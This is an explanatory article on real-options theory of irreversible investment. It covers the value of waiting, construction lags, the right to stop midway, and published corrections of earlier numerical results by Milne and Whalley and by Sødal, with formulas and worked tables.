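# Time to build and the value of waiting to invest

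## Why waiting to invest can pay

Real-options theory is the branch of economics and finance that studies when to invest in a project if its value is uncertain and the money cannot be recovered. The name comes from the stock market, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a similar right, because it can pay the building cost now or later. Holders of call options often do better by waiting than by using them as soon as they could make a profit, and in the 1980s economists worked out how far the same is true of factories, oil fields and canals.

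Most large projects also take years to finish. The shortest time between starting a project and having it in use is called its time to build, or lag. The lag complicates the theory because an investor who waits for good news must then wait for the factory to be built. The founding models leave out the lag, but they are still the place to begin because the gain from waiting is easiest to see when building takes no time.

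### Spending that nobody can undo

The theory developed as a correction to the net present value (NPV) rule, under which an investor goes ahead with a project as soon as its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Both are discounted, meaning scaled down for the interest that money earns in the meantime. Business schools teach the rule, and Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, accepts it when the investor can reverse the purchase later or when the choice is now or never.

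Most big projects are irreversible and can be delayed, though delay may be expensive. Spending is irreversible when the investor cannot recover it, usually because the thing bought has only one use. If demand for steel falls, the owner of a steel plant can sell it only to other steel firms, which face the same slump and will pay less for it. Advertising is worth nothing to other firms, and a firm loses part of what it spent on hiring and training a worker when the worker leaves.

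*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) opens with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can always postpone the canal, but it cannot restore the ecology after building it. (Environmental economists study a closely related asymmetry called quasi-option value.) McDonald and Siegel argue that the net present value (NPV) rule discounts correctly but leaves out the alternative of waiting, because it compares building today only with never building. Building today and building next year are mutually exclusive projects, so the government should choose the one with the larger NPV.

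### A factory and one year of doubt

Pindyck illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800 and produces one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and investors can spread the risk widely enough that they ask no extra return for it.

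If the firm builds now, it expects $100 a year starting at once, a stream worth $1,100 today. Subtracting the $800 cost leaves $300, so the firm should build under the NPV rule. If it instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, then half the time it spends and earns nothing. The other half, it pays $800 next year, or $727 in today's money, for a stream of $150 a year worth $1,500 today, a gain of $773. Waiting is therefore worth $386 on average, $86 more than building now. This $86 is the value of waiting, the gain from keeping the choice to invest later instead of committing now. The lost option can also be counted as a cost. By building now, the firm gives up an opportunity worth $386, so the full cost is $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

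The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on the firm being averse to risk. Pindyck lets the firm sell widgets forward on a futures market, which removes all the uncertainty from its income. The factory built today is still worth $300, and waiting is still better.

Whether the firm should wait depends on the numbers. If the factory costs less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the sales it would lose by waiting outweigh the protection that waiting gives. The same is true at a cost of $800 if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent. The $642 threshold means that a factory worth $1,100 has to be worth about 1.7 times its cost before building at once is best. The trigger is the level of value, price or capacity at which it becomes best to start. The mark-up is the ratio of the best trigger to the trigger under the NPV rule, and it is a convenient measure of how much waiting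 is worth.

### Only the bad news counts

The $86 comes entirely from the possibility that the price falls. Bernanke (1980) had already worked out why in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a paper on why investment swings over the business cycle. His rule is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

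Pindyck's factory fits the rule exactly. In next year's money, a year's delay costs the firm $110 in sales and saves it $80 of interest on the $800, a net cost of $30. Waiting also avoids an even chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $550, which is an expected loss of $125. The difference of $95, discounted by one year, is the $86 gain from waiting.

The good price of $150 does not enter that calculation, because if the price rises, the firm owns the factory from next year on under either plan. If the good price were $300, building now would be worth $1,050 and waiting $1,136, and the gap would still be $86. The gap does depend on the bad price. It grows to $211 if the bad price is $25 instead of $50, and it disappears at about $67, above which the firm should build immediately.

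This is the bad news principle, which Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, quotes from the published version of Bernanke's article: given the current return, willingness to invest depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Maoz extends it to a project whose profit can step up or down in every period, forever. The profit at which a firm should enter, called the trigger, depends only on what can happen at that level and below. If a government capped profits at a level above the trigger, the project would be worth less, but the entry decision would not change. The cap would change a trigger stated as project value instead of current profit, because project value includes all the good years still to come.

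A large net present value thus does not guarantee that it is time to invest. Bernanke gives an example in which every available investment is profitable but nobody invests. An energy-importing country faces a new cartel that may or may not last. Its firms can buy energy-using machines, which earn a lot if the cartel collapses and little if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which earn a middling amount in both cases. Idle resources earn nothing. Even investors who are indifferent to risk may then leave resources idle, because the energy-saving machine would be a mistake if the cartel collapsed and the energy-using one would be a mistake if it survived. With even odds of survival and a yearly discount factor of 0.9, they wait if each of the three returns is less than 82 per cent of the next one up. Raising all three returns can reduce investment. If the highest is multiplied by a thousand,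 the middle one by a hundred and the lowest by ten, investment may drop to zero. It resumes in a burst once the cartel has lasted long enough for people to believe it will survive.

### Project values that never settle

In both examples the uncertainty eventually ends. In McDonald and Siegel's model, which became the standard one, it never does. An investor can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The investor knows the current value of V but not its future values. V follows a geometric Brownian motion, which means that it changes continuously, its percentage change over any period is random and independent of past changes, and the spread of its possible values widens with time. Its two parameters are the expected growth rate α and the volatility σ, the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes.

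Waiting also has a cost. If investors require 8 per cent a year from an asset as risky as this one, and its value is expected to grow by 2 per cent, the other 6 per cent has to come from what the asset earns. In Pindyck's example of an apartment building, the owner collects the rent, but someone who holds only the right to build it does not. The cost of delay, δ, is this forgone rent as a share of V.

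Let F(V) be the worth of the right to invest. Pindyck finds it by combining that right with a bet against the project itself, sized so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. The combination carries no risk, so it must earn the riskless interest rate r, and this forces F to satisfy

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

Three conditions fix the solution. The right is worthless if V is zero. At the trigger V\* it is worth exactly what investing would yield, V\* − I. And at that point its value must rise one for one with V, since otherwise the investor could do better by choosing a slightly different trigger. The result is

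V\* = I · β/(β − 1), where β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²}.

β is above 1 whenever δ is positive, so the trigger lies above the cost. Under the NPV rule, the investor would invest once V = I, and the trigger is β/(β − 1) times that threshold.

If r = 0.02, δ = 0.06 and σ = 0.20, then β is 3.30 and the mark-up is 1.43. For example, a firm considering a project that costs $6 million should wait until the project is worth $8.6 million. If the project is worth $7 million today, investing now yields $1 million, while the right to invest later is worth $1.32 million. Even if the project is worth $6 million, so that its NPV is zero, the right is worth $0.79 million.

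Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare choosing a trigger to setting a monopolist's price, which helps explain the 8.6. A higher trigger brings a bigger margin, but later, so the investor must discount it more heavily. Starting from V = 6, a trigger of 7 gives a margin of 1 and an expected discount factor of 0.60, for a value of 0.60. A trigger of 11 gives a margin of 5 and a discount factor of 0.135, for a value of 0.68. The best trigger, 8.6, gives a margin of 2.6 and a discount factor of 0.30, for the value of 0.79 above. Maoz objects that this reading suits a project with a single payoff. Where the project pays a stream of profits, he argues, the later and larger benefit cancels out of the comparison, and the choice is between collecting profits during the delay and paying the cost later. The two accounts lead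 to the same trigger, but Maoz's keeps the bad news principle visible.

### What moves the mark-up

The formula gives these mark-ups when the interest rate is 2 per cent:

| Volatility σ | δ = 0.03 | δ = 0.06 | δ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 1.19 |
| 0.30 | 2.94 | 1.91 | 1.42 |
| 0.40 | 4.17 | 2.54 | 1.74 |

Higher volatility raises the trigger, and none of these figures is extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the American stock market at 0.20, and Pindyck thinks 0.20 or 0.30 is conservative for many projects. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is to wait until a project is worth twice its cost, if its value is not expected to rise or fall on average and its variance σ² equals the interest rate. In *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, Pindyck (1986) gets numbers of the same order for a firm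 choosing its capacity. In his example, the level of demand that justifies one more unit of capacity is 1.5 when demand is certain, 2.45 when σ is 0.2 and 3.44 when σ is 0.4.

A higher cost of delay, δ, lowers the trigger. As δ grows without bound, so does β, the mark-up shrinks to 1 and the NPV rule returns. As δ falls to zero, β falls to 1 and the trigger becomes infinite. With σ at 0.20, a δ of 0.001 already puts the trigger at forty times the cost. If δ were zero, nobody would ever invest, however valuable the project, because the right to invest would gain everything that the project gains and holding it would cost nothing.

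Things other than rent can also raise the cost of delay. McDonald and Siegel allow for a rival whose invention could suddenly make the project worthless. If the chance of that is 5 per cent a year and the project's growth is otherwise unchanged, the mark-up in the example falls from 1.43 to 1.35.

The effect of interest rates depends on what is held fixed, so results in the literature can look contradictory. If r rises from 0.02 to 0.05 while δ stays at 0.06, as in Pindyck, the mark-up rises to 1.67 because the present value of the future investment cost falls. McDonald and Siegel instead hold the growth rate of V fixed, so δ rises with r and the mark-up falls to 1.37.

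These results are simple partly because of the assumptions behind them. The mark-up is a constant multiple only because, under geometric Brownian motion, a 10 per cent rise is equally likely at every level. Dixit and colleagues also analyse a project whose value tends to return to a normal level, and there the right margin depends on how far above normal the value is. The hedging argument requires a traded asset that moves in step with V, which a wholly new product may not have. The investor can still use the formula, but has to choose a discount rate by judgment. If the project's value tends to move with the wider stock market, more volatility also raises the return that investors require. McDonald and Siegel find that this can outweigh the direct effect of volatility and make the right to invest less valuable.

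All these models also assume that construction takes no time. Pindyck's factory "can be built instantly", and the firm in his 1986 model adds capacity instantly too. McDonald and Siegel's investor pays I and immediately receives a project worth V. An investor who waits therefore loses only the earnings of the waiting period, and starts earning as soon as the news turns good.

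## Building in steps, and the right to stop midway

A new line of aircraft takes eight to ten years to go from engineering to final tooling, and an underground mine or a large petrochemical plant usually takes at least five or six. *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) cites these figures as a reason to include construction time in the theory. A long building period delays a project's income and spreads the spending over years in which the builder may see reasons to stop. Delay alone does not change the mark-up, but the chance to stop reduces it. The early literature did not separate these two effects, so it helps to begin with a builder who has to finish whatever he starts.

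### A lag with no way out

Suppose a project costs I in total and takes T years to build, with spending at a constant rate of I/T. Once work begins, the builder must finish it. Milne and Whalley (1996), in *New Analysis of a Model of Time to Build*, solved this case exactly.

The stream of spending is worth (I/(rT))·(1 − e^(−rT)) today, a little less than I because many of the bills come later. The finished project would be worth V if the builder had it now. In fact he gets it T years from now and misses T years of earnings at the rate δ, so his claim on it is worth only V·e^(−δT). Under the NPV rule he starts when the two sums are equal, which happens at

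V_NPV = (I/(rT)) · (e^(δT) − e^((δ−r)T)).

The best trigger follows from the same steps as in McDonald and Siegel's model, with the net value of starting in place of V − I. The result is

V_c = β/(β − 1) · V_NPV.

The mark-up β/(β − 1) is the same as when building is instantaneous, and it does not depend on the construction time T. When T is fixed, the builder exchanges a known sum for an asset that is always worth the same fraction of V. That asset rises and falls by the same percentages as V, so the problem is the instantaneous one with the cost and the payoff rescaled. Waiting a year delays completion by a year, however long building takes.

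With r = 0.02, δ = 0.06 and σ = 0.20, a project that costs $6 million and takes six years has outlays worth $5.65 million today, an NPV trigger of $8.1 million and a best trigger of $11.6 million. Other building times give these triggers, in millions of dollars:

| Years to build | NPV trigger | Best trigger | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 1.43 |
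| 12 | 11.0 | 15.7 | 1.43 |

The gap between the two triggers grows from $2.6 million to almost $4.8 million, but their ratio stays the same. Lags therefore seem to make waiting more valuable only when the effect is measured in dollars.

A higher cost of delay, δ, now has two opposing effects on the best trigger. It makes waiting more expensive, which lowers the mark-up, but it also raises the cost of the earnings missed during construction, which raises the NPV trigger. In the three-year version of the project, the best trigger falls from 16.2 at δ = 0.02 to 10.0 at δ = 0.12. In the twelve-year version, it falls from 17.8 at δ = 0.02 to 14.7 at δ = 0.04, then climbs to 26.9 at δ = 0.12. Majd and Pindyck found this pattern numerically and concluded that the estimate of δ is an especially critical input for slow projects.

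### A factory paid for in two instalments

Pindyck's example of an $800 widget factory can be adapted to show what changes when the builder may stop midway. In the original, waiting a year to see whether the price went to $150 or $50 gained $86. Here, the prices and the 10 per cent interest rate are the same, but the factory takes a year to build, with $200 due at the start and $600 next year, when sales begin.

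If the builder has to make the second payment, starting now costs $745 and brings in sales worth $1,000 today, a net gain of $255. If he waits and the price rises, the project will then be worth $755 ($1,500 of sales, less $200, less $545 for the later payment). The price has a one-half chance of rising, and the gain would come a year from now, so waiting is worth $343 today. That is $88 more than starting now, almost the same advantage as without the lag.

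Suppose instead that he may skip the second payment. If the price drops to $50, the finished factory would be worth $550 but completing it would cost another $600, so he stops and saves $50. That saving has a 50% chance of occurring and comes a year from now, so it is worth $23 today, and starting now is therefore worth $277. Waiting is still worth $343, because a builder who waits starts only after the price has settled and never has a reason to stop. The gain from waiting drops to $66.

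Waiting and stopping protect the builder against the same bad news, which is why having one makes the other less valuable. In Bernanke's terms, the right to stop makes the possible mistake smaller. How much smaller depends on how the bill is split:

| Paid now | Paid next year | Gain from waiting if he must finish | Gain from waiting if he may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $750 | $81 | −$10 |
| $200 | $600 | $88 | $66 |
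| $600 | $200 | $108 | $108 |

If $600 is due at the start, the right to stop is worthless. Even at the low price the factory is worth $550, and finishing it costs only another $200, since the $600 is gone either way. If only $50 is due at the start, the builder should not wait. He risks a small sum to have the factory a year earlier if the price rises. He is indifferent between starting now and waiting when the first payment is about $70.

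### Every payment buys the right to make the next

Majd and Pindyck (*Journal of Financial Economics*, 1987) built a continuous version of this problem. The builder needs to spend a further K to finish. He can spend at any rate up to k per year, so the project takes at least K/k years, and he can stop and resume at any moment without cost. He cannot recover money already spent. The value V of the finished project fluctuates whether or not he is building.

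A project built in steps is a compound option, meaning an option whose payoff is another option, because each dollar spent buys the right to spend the next one. Pindyck illustrates this with an oil company that first buys reserves, which give it the right to drill development wells, which in turn give it the right to produce. The company works backwards, calculating the oil price at which drilling pays, then what undrilled reserves are worth, and then the price at which to buy reserves.

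Since starting and stopping cost nothing, the builder does best to spend at full speed or not at all. He builds when V is above a trigger V\*(K), which depends on the remaining cost K, and pauses when V is below it. This all-or-nothing rule also depends on the assumption that he can hedge the risk or does not mind it. Delaney (2021), in *A Model of Investment under Uncertainty with Time to Build*, studies a risk-averse manager who can hedge only part of the risk in his project's cost, and finds that the manager varies his rate of spending with the remaining cost and waits longer to begin the more risk-averse he is.

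Let F(V, K) be the worth of the programme while he is building and f(V, K) its worth while he is not. The hedging argument behind the instantaneous model gives one equation for each:

½σ²V²F_VV + (r − δ)VF_V − rF − kF_K − k = 0 while building,

½σ²V²f_VV + (r − δ)Vf_V − rf = 0 while paused.

The subscripts stand for rates of change, so F_K is the change in the programme's worth when the remaining cost rises by a dollar. The paused equation is the one from the model without a lag. The building equation has two more terms, for the money going out (k) and the progress it buys (−kF_K). Majd and Pindyck attach five conditions:

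- F(V, 0) = V. With nothing left to pay, the programme is worth the finished project.
- F_V approaches e^(−δK/k) as V becomes very large. The builder will then almost certainly go straight through, so an extra dollar of V counts in full except for the earnings he misses on the way.
- f(0, K) = 0, f = F at V = V\*(K), and f_V = F_V at V = V\*(K). These three carry over from the model without a lag, with F in place of V − I.

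The building equation has no formula as its solution, so Majd and Pindyck solved it on a grid, starting from the finished project and stepping back a quarter of a million dollars at a time. For the $6 million project with the usual parameters (r = 0.02, δ = 0.06, σ = 0.20, k = $1 million a year) they report these triggers, in millions:

| Cost still to come | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
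| Trigger | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The project value needed to justify building (the trigger) falls as work proceeds, because the builder has less left to pay and less time to wait, and the money already spent no longer matters. If a project is worth $8 million, the builder should not start it with all $6 million still to pay, should pause with $5 million left, and should continue with $4 million left.

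Changing the volatility and the cost of delay gives these triggers for starting the same project:

| | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.06 | δ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.10 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| σ = 0.20 | 20.1 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| σ = 0.40 | 121.5 | 24.5 | 20.1 |
| NPV trigger (no uncertainty) | 6.4 | 8.1 | 11.6 |

Majd and Pindyck calculated the first three rows, and the last comes from the formula for V_NPV. One of their two conclusions was that firms following a simple NPV rule could over-invest grossly, since at σ = 0.20 and δ = 0.06 the trigger is about double the $5.65 million that the outlays are worth today. But much of that gap comes from the missing years of earnings, which any competent NPV calculation would include. Allowing for them raises the threshold from $5.65 million to $8.1 million. Uncertainty then raises it to $11.0 million, a mark-up of 1.36 times.

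They also concluded that the freedom to adjust spending along the way magnifies the depressing effect of uncertainty on investment. Pindyck repeated in 1990 that time to build magnifies the effects of irreversibility and uncertainty. He reasoned that a longer construction period leaves more doubt about the project's value on completion, and that V is expected to grow more slowly than investors require. In the example of the factory with two instalments, however, the freedom to stop made the builder less inclined to wait. Majd and Pindyck also looked for the effect in aggregate data by adding measures of stock market volatility to regressions that explained investment, but these measures were not statistically significant.

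A separate calculation in the paper gives the value of being able to build faster. If the finished project would be worth $10 million today, cutting the minimum building time from twelve years to six adds $0.98 million to the value of the right to build it. At $15 million, the same cut adds $2.76 million. With instant construction, the right would be worth $4 million in the first case and $9 million in the second. The exact formula for a builder who cannot stop gives almost the same gains from the faster schedule, $0.97 million and $2.83 million.

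### The condition they left out

Milne and Whalley noticed a problem when they compared their exact solution with Majd and Pindyck's published numbers. The two agree, even though Majd and Pindyck's builder can pause and Milne and Whalley's cannot. A programme that can be paused has to be worth more. Milne and Whalley's solution also satisfies all five of Majd and Pindyck's conditions, so those conditions cannot be enough to describe a builder who can pause.

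Counting the unknowns leads to the same result. Finding F, f and V\* together takes six conditions, and Majd and Pindyck had five. The missing one is

F_K = −1 at V = V\*(K).

When the builder is about to pause, another dollar of spending must add exactly one dollar to the value of the programme. If it adds more, he should keep building, and if it adds less, he should already have stopped. Majd and Pindyck's numbers are inconsistent with this rule. At their starting trigger of 11.02, spending the first million raises the programme's value from 2.02 to 3.34, a gain of $1.32 per dollar, so a builder in that position should not be close to pausing.

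Milne and Whalley found two further signs of error in the published results. First, above the trigger, the published values are slightly lower than those of a project that the builder cannot stop, although the right to stop cannot make a project worth less. For instance, with the finished project at 42.52 and all $6 million still to pay, the published value is 23.70 and the formula without stopping gives 24.01. Second, the published triggers equal V_c to within the accuracy of Majd and Pindyck's grid, on which neighbouring values of V are 16 per cent apart. For remaining costs of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives V_c as 11.6, 9.2, 7.0, 5.0, 3.2 and 1.5.

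The grid was even less accurate at high volatility. For σ = 0.40, the formula gives V_c as 37.2, 20.5 and 20.2 at the three values of δ, while the published triggers are 121.5, 24.5 and 20.1. Since V_c is an upper limit on the true trigger, the published 121.5 is more than three times the true value. These errors account for some of the apparent magnification. At δ = 0.06, the published trigger rises 2.7-fold when σ goes from 0.10 to 0.40, while V_c rises 2.3-fold, as the trigger does when building takes no time.

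The mistake came from borrowing a standard method for valuing American put options, which give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price at any time. The holder of a put knows what he will get by exercising it, but a builder who pauses gets a half-built project, whose value depends on how much remains to be paid and must itself be calculated. Majd and Pindyck's procedure calculated the programme's value across the whole grid before using it to locate the trigger, so that value could not include the gain from pausing later.

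In *'Time to build, option value and investment decisions'* (2000), Milne and Whalley solved for the programme's value and the trigger together. They divided the remaining spending into a few steps, solved an ordinary differential equation at each step, working back from completion, and extrapolated from five increasingly fine approximations. Their correction appeared in the same journal as the original.

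### What the right to stop does to the mark-up

The corrected trigger always lies below V_c. The right to stop midway is worth most when the project is marginal and least when V is high, so it adds more to the value of starting early than to the value of starting late. Milne and Whalley prove this and find that the effect grows with longer lags and higher volatility.

Their clearest example has r = 0.04, δ = 0.12 and a high volatility of 0.50. If the builder must finish, the mark-up is 2.2 whatever the lag. If he can stop, it is about 1.6 when building takes three years and less than 1.1 when it takes twelve. With the twelve-year lag, the NPV rule is nearly right, although the project is far more uncertain than the stock market. The 2000 abstract describes a "naive" NPV rule as sometimes an appropriate initial guide. Higher volatility still raises the trigger in these calculations, but by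 less than in the instantaneous model.

The result depends on a high cost of delay as well as a long lag. Milne and Whalley found that V\*/V_c, the trigger with the right to stop divided by the trigger without it, does not change with δ, within the accuracy of their numbers. In the twelve-year example, the ratio is a little under one half. If δ is 0.03 instead of 0.12, the mark-up for a builder who must finish is 6.3, so the right to stop lowers it to about 3. A firm that applied the NPV rule in that case would start far too early.

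This independence from δ turns out to be exact. Take β times the programme's worth and subtract V times its slope. The equations for that combination are those of a simpler builder, who can quit but never resume and whose costs are β/(β − 1) times as high. The best trigger is therefore a product:

V\* = V_NPV · β/(β − 1) · s.

Here s is the fraction of the NPV trigger at which a builder who can abandon the project but not pause it would give up. It is less than 1 and depends on the interest rate, the volatility and the lag, but not on δ. The factor β/(β − 1) accounts for the right to wait, and s accounts for the right to stop. For the $6 million project over six years, s is about 0.90, so the right to stop lowers the trigger from about $11.6 million to about $10.5 million and the mark-up from 1.43 to 1.30. At moderate volatility and a lag of this length, it removes a little less than a third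 of the premium for waiting.

Milne and Whalley also report that the mark-up tends to 1 as the lag or the cost of delay grows, which would make the NPV trigger a floor. They based this on calculations for lags of up to twelve years, not on a proof, and it does not hold in general. As T grows without limit, s approaches 2r/(2r + σ²). With the six-year example's parameters, this limit is one half and the mark-up tends to 0.72. In the high-volatility example, the mark-up falls from 2.2 with no lag to 1.6, then 1.1, and eventually 0.54 as the lag grows. With δ at 0.03, however, it never falls below 1.5.

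A mark-up below 1 means the builder should start a project that would lose money on average if he had to finish it. The two-instalment factory is an example if it costs $20 now and $1,100 next year. A builder committed to both payments expects to lose $20. One who can skip the second payment expects to gain $230 by starting now and $218 by waiting, so he should start now, even though he will abandon the project half the time.

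Bar-Ilan and Strange (1998), in *A model of sequential investment*, reach a related result for a project in two stages, each of which takes time. They solve the model for firms that can suspend work between stages at no cost, at some cost, or not at all. If suspension is free, the lags are long, and the product's price is uncertain enough, the first stage is justified at a lower price than the second. They call this first-stage spending "exploratory" investment.

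### Where builders can really stop

This part of the theory depends on how freely the builder can pause. Kauppinen, Salo and Siddiqui (2016), in *The Impact of Uncertain Revenues and Costs on Time-to-Build Projects*, say that Majd and Pindyck's model fits well when the work has several stages and the investor can halt between them, and even better when the investor can also halt within a stage. The harder it is to stop, the less appropriate the model becomes. They mention electricity transmission lines, which go from planning permission to putting up the towers to restoring the land.

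Kauppinen and colleagues add a second uncertainty to the model, the cost of running the finished project. They find that a faster expected fall in running costs can make an investor start sooner. In their main example, a €6 million project that takes six years to build, speeding up the expected fall from 10 to 20 per cent a year lowers the trigger for starting when running costs are high. An investor who starts today will not run the project for six years, by which time costs are expected to have fallen. With instant construction, a faster fall has the opposite effect because it gives the investor a reason to wait.

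They also find that the best trigger is above the NPV trigger in every case they tried, and they say that the freedom to stop reinforces the usual effect of volatility. This is weak evidence against Milne and Whalley. The conditions that Kauppinen and colleagues list at the trigger cover the level of the programme's value and its slopes in revenue and running cost, but not the requirement that the last dollar spent add exactly a dollar of value. Their triggers may therefore be too high for the same reason that the 1987 ones were. Their finding about falling running costs should still hold, because it comes from the lag and would apply even to a builder who could not stop.

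Pausing also costs money in practice. Majd and Pindyck acknowledge that a firm would have to keep a half-built factory from rusting and hold on to the workers and equipment needed to resume, but they leave these costs out for simplicity. As these costs rise, the builder pauses less often, and the trigger should move back towards that of a builder who has to finish. For the six-year, $6 million project, the trigger would then be between $10.5 million and $11.6 million.

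## When a long lag makes uncertainty speed investment up

A firm that cannot halt construction may still be able to close the finished project. For example, a mining company can close a mine when the copper price falls below the cost of extraction. In *Investment Lags*, Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) concluded that when a firm has this option and building takes years, greater uncertainty can make it invest sooner, the opposite of the usual result. Their reasoning was correct, but a mistake in their calculations made the effect look much stronger than it is.

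### A firm that may leave the market

The firm in their model can make one unit of a product per year at an operating cost of w. The product's price P follows a geometric Brownian motion with expected growth µ and volatility σ, and the firm discounts future money at a rate ρ. If the firm decides to enter the market, it waits T years, pays an entry cost k and starts selling. From then on it can leave whenever it likes, possibly at an exit cost l. To return later, it must wait another T years and pay k again.

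The firm therefore needs an entry trigger, P_H, and a lower exit trigger, P_L. At prices between them, an idle firm stays idle and an active firm stays active, which economists call inertia.

Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck (2014), in *Investment Lags: A Numerical Approach*, set out the solution by following the firm through three states. An idle firm earns nothing, so its value comes entirely from the right to enter:

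V₀(P) = B·P^β.

An active firm is worth what it would earn by producing forever, plus the value of the right to leave:

V₁(P) = P/(ρ − µ) − w/ρ + A·P^α.

β and α are the positive and negative solutions of ½σ²x(x − 1) + µx − ρ = 0, and β is the same number that sets the mark-up in the model without a lag.

In the third state, the firm is waiting for its plant. It neither earns nor spends while it waits, so its value is the expected discounted value of the choice it will face when the plant is ready. If the price is then P_L or higher, the firm starts producing and is worth V₁; otherwise it leaves at once and is worth V₀ − l. It owes the entry cost k in both cases.

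The four remaining unknowns are A, B and the two triggers. Four conditions determine them, because values and slopes must match at each trigger, as they do in McDonald and Siegel's model. *Entry-exit decisions with implementation delay under uncertainty* (2015) later treated the problem more rigorously, using optimal stopping theory.

Bar-Ilan and Strange's firm never gives up partway through the lag, because it pays nothing until the end and the price may recover before then. Giving up early would only avoid the operating losses that would come after completion. Majd and Pindyck's builder pays as he goes, so he can save money by stopping.

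### Sødal's correction

In Bar-Ilan and Strange's main example, the lag is six years, the operating cost and the entry cost are both 1, leaving is free, the discount rate is 2.5 per cent and the price has no expected growth. Under the NPV rule, the firm should enter when the price reaches 1.025, which covers the operating cost and the interest on the entry cost. This threshold is the same with or without the lag because the firm pays for the plant on delivery.

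Bar-Ilan and Strange reported that, with the six-year lag, the best entry trigger is lowest, at 0.960, when volatility is about 0.13. A firm facing a moderately uncertain price would then enter at a lower price than a firm facing no uncertainty.

Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, found that a technical error had affected all of their numerical results. They had confused σ, the volatility over one year, with σ√T, the spread that builds up over the whole lag. Bar-Ilan and Strange already knew about the error when he contacted them, and had suggested an erratum. His corrected triggers for the same example are:

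| Volatility σ | Exit, no lag | Entry, no lag | Exit, six-year lag | Entry, six-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.000 | 1.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.834 | 1.243 | 0.793 | 1.146 |
| 0.14 | 0.795 | 1.312 | 0.736 | 1.151 |
| 0.20 | 0.751 | 1.405 | 0.666 | 1.145 |
| 0.32 | 0.682 | 1.586 | 0.551 | 1.112 |
| 0.45 | 0.623 | 1.791 | 0.450 | 1.072 |
| 0.71 | 0.539 | 2.221 | 0.308 | 1.031 |
| 1.00 | 0.474 | 2.753 | 0.206 | 1.078 |

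With the lag, the entry trigger still rises and then falls as volatility grows, but it stays above 1.025. Its low point of 1.031 comes at a volatility of 0.71, about three and a half times the figure that McDonald and Siegel used for the American stock market. At the volatility where Bar-Ilan and Strange placed their minimum, the lag would have to exceed twelve years to bring the trigger below 1.025. Sødal considers such a lag unlikely for a plant that costs no more to build than to run for a year. Al-Foraih and colleagues solved the model by a different numerical method and got the same triggers, 1.146 for entry and 0.793 for exit, at a volatility of 0.10.

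The corrected numbers support a weaker claim, that a long lag can make the entry decision almost insensitive to uncertainty. When volatility rises from 0.10 to 0.32, the entry trigger rises by 28 per cent with no lag and falls by 3 per cent with a six-year lag. At a volatility of 0.20, the lag reduces the mark-up from 1.37 to 1.12.

The lag speeds up entry but delays exit. At the same volatility, the firm stays until the price falls to 0.666, compared with 0.751 without the lag, because coming back would take another six years. Since the exit trigger falls too, the range of prices in which the firm does nothing shrinks less than the fall in the entry trigger alone suggests. The entry trigger is 1.87 times the exit trigger without the lag and 1.72 times with it.

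### What a year's delay costs

Suppose two firms build identical plants that take six years to complete, and one starts a year after the other. The later firm finishes a year later, so it misses the first year's margin (the price minus the operating cost), but it also pays for its plant a year later, which saves a year's interest on the entry cost.

When building takes no time, the firm knows the margin it gives up by waiting, because it is today's margin. With a six-year lag, it has to guess the margin six years ahead. If the firm can stop producing when it would lose money, that margin cannot fall below zero. A wider range of possible prices then raises the expected margin, because very high prices increase the margin while very low prices cannot make it negative.

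For example, take a product with a price of 100, an operating cost of 100 and no expected price growth. If the firm can stop producing at will, its expected margin after T years is 100·[2N(σ√T/2) − 1], where N is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. That gives:

| Volatility σ | Margin after 1 year | Margin after 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 38 |

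A firm that had to keep producing would expect a margin of zero in all four cases, because its profits at high prices and its losses at low ones cancel out. The formula depends on volatility and time only through σ√T, so a longer lag increases the effect of a given volatility.

A long lag makes good news matter to the decision to invest. In Pindyck's widget factory, the size of the good price made no difference, because a firm that waited could own the factory as soon as the price rose. When building takes six years, a firm that waited has no plant for part of the time the price is high. In Sødal's account of Bar-Ilan and Strange's argument, investing early acts like insurance against missing that profit.

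Uncertainty also continues to make waiting more attractive for the usual reason, that the price may fall. The two effects are easiest to compare for a firm that can stop and restart production at no cost, selling a product with no expected price growth. Let M(P) be the margin it expects at completion if today's price is P:

M(P) = P·N(d) − w·N(d − σ√T), where d = [ln(P/w) + σ²T/2]/(σ√T).

Delay costs the firm M(P) − ρk per year, counted in money at the completion date. The best trigger P\* is the price at which a weighted average of this cost over all lower prices is zero:

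∫ [M(P) − ρk]·P^(β−2) dP = 0, integrating from 0 to P\*.

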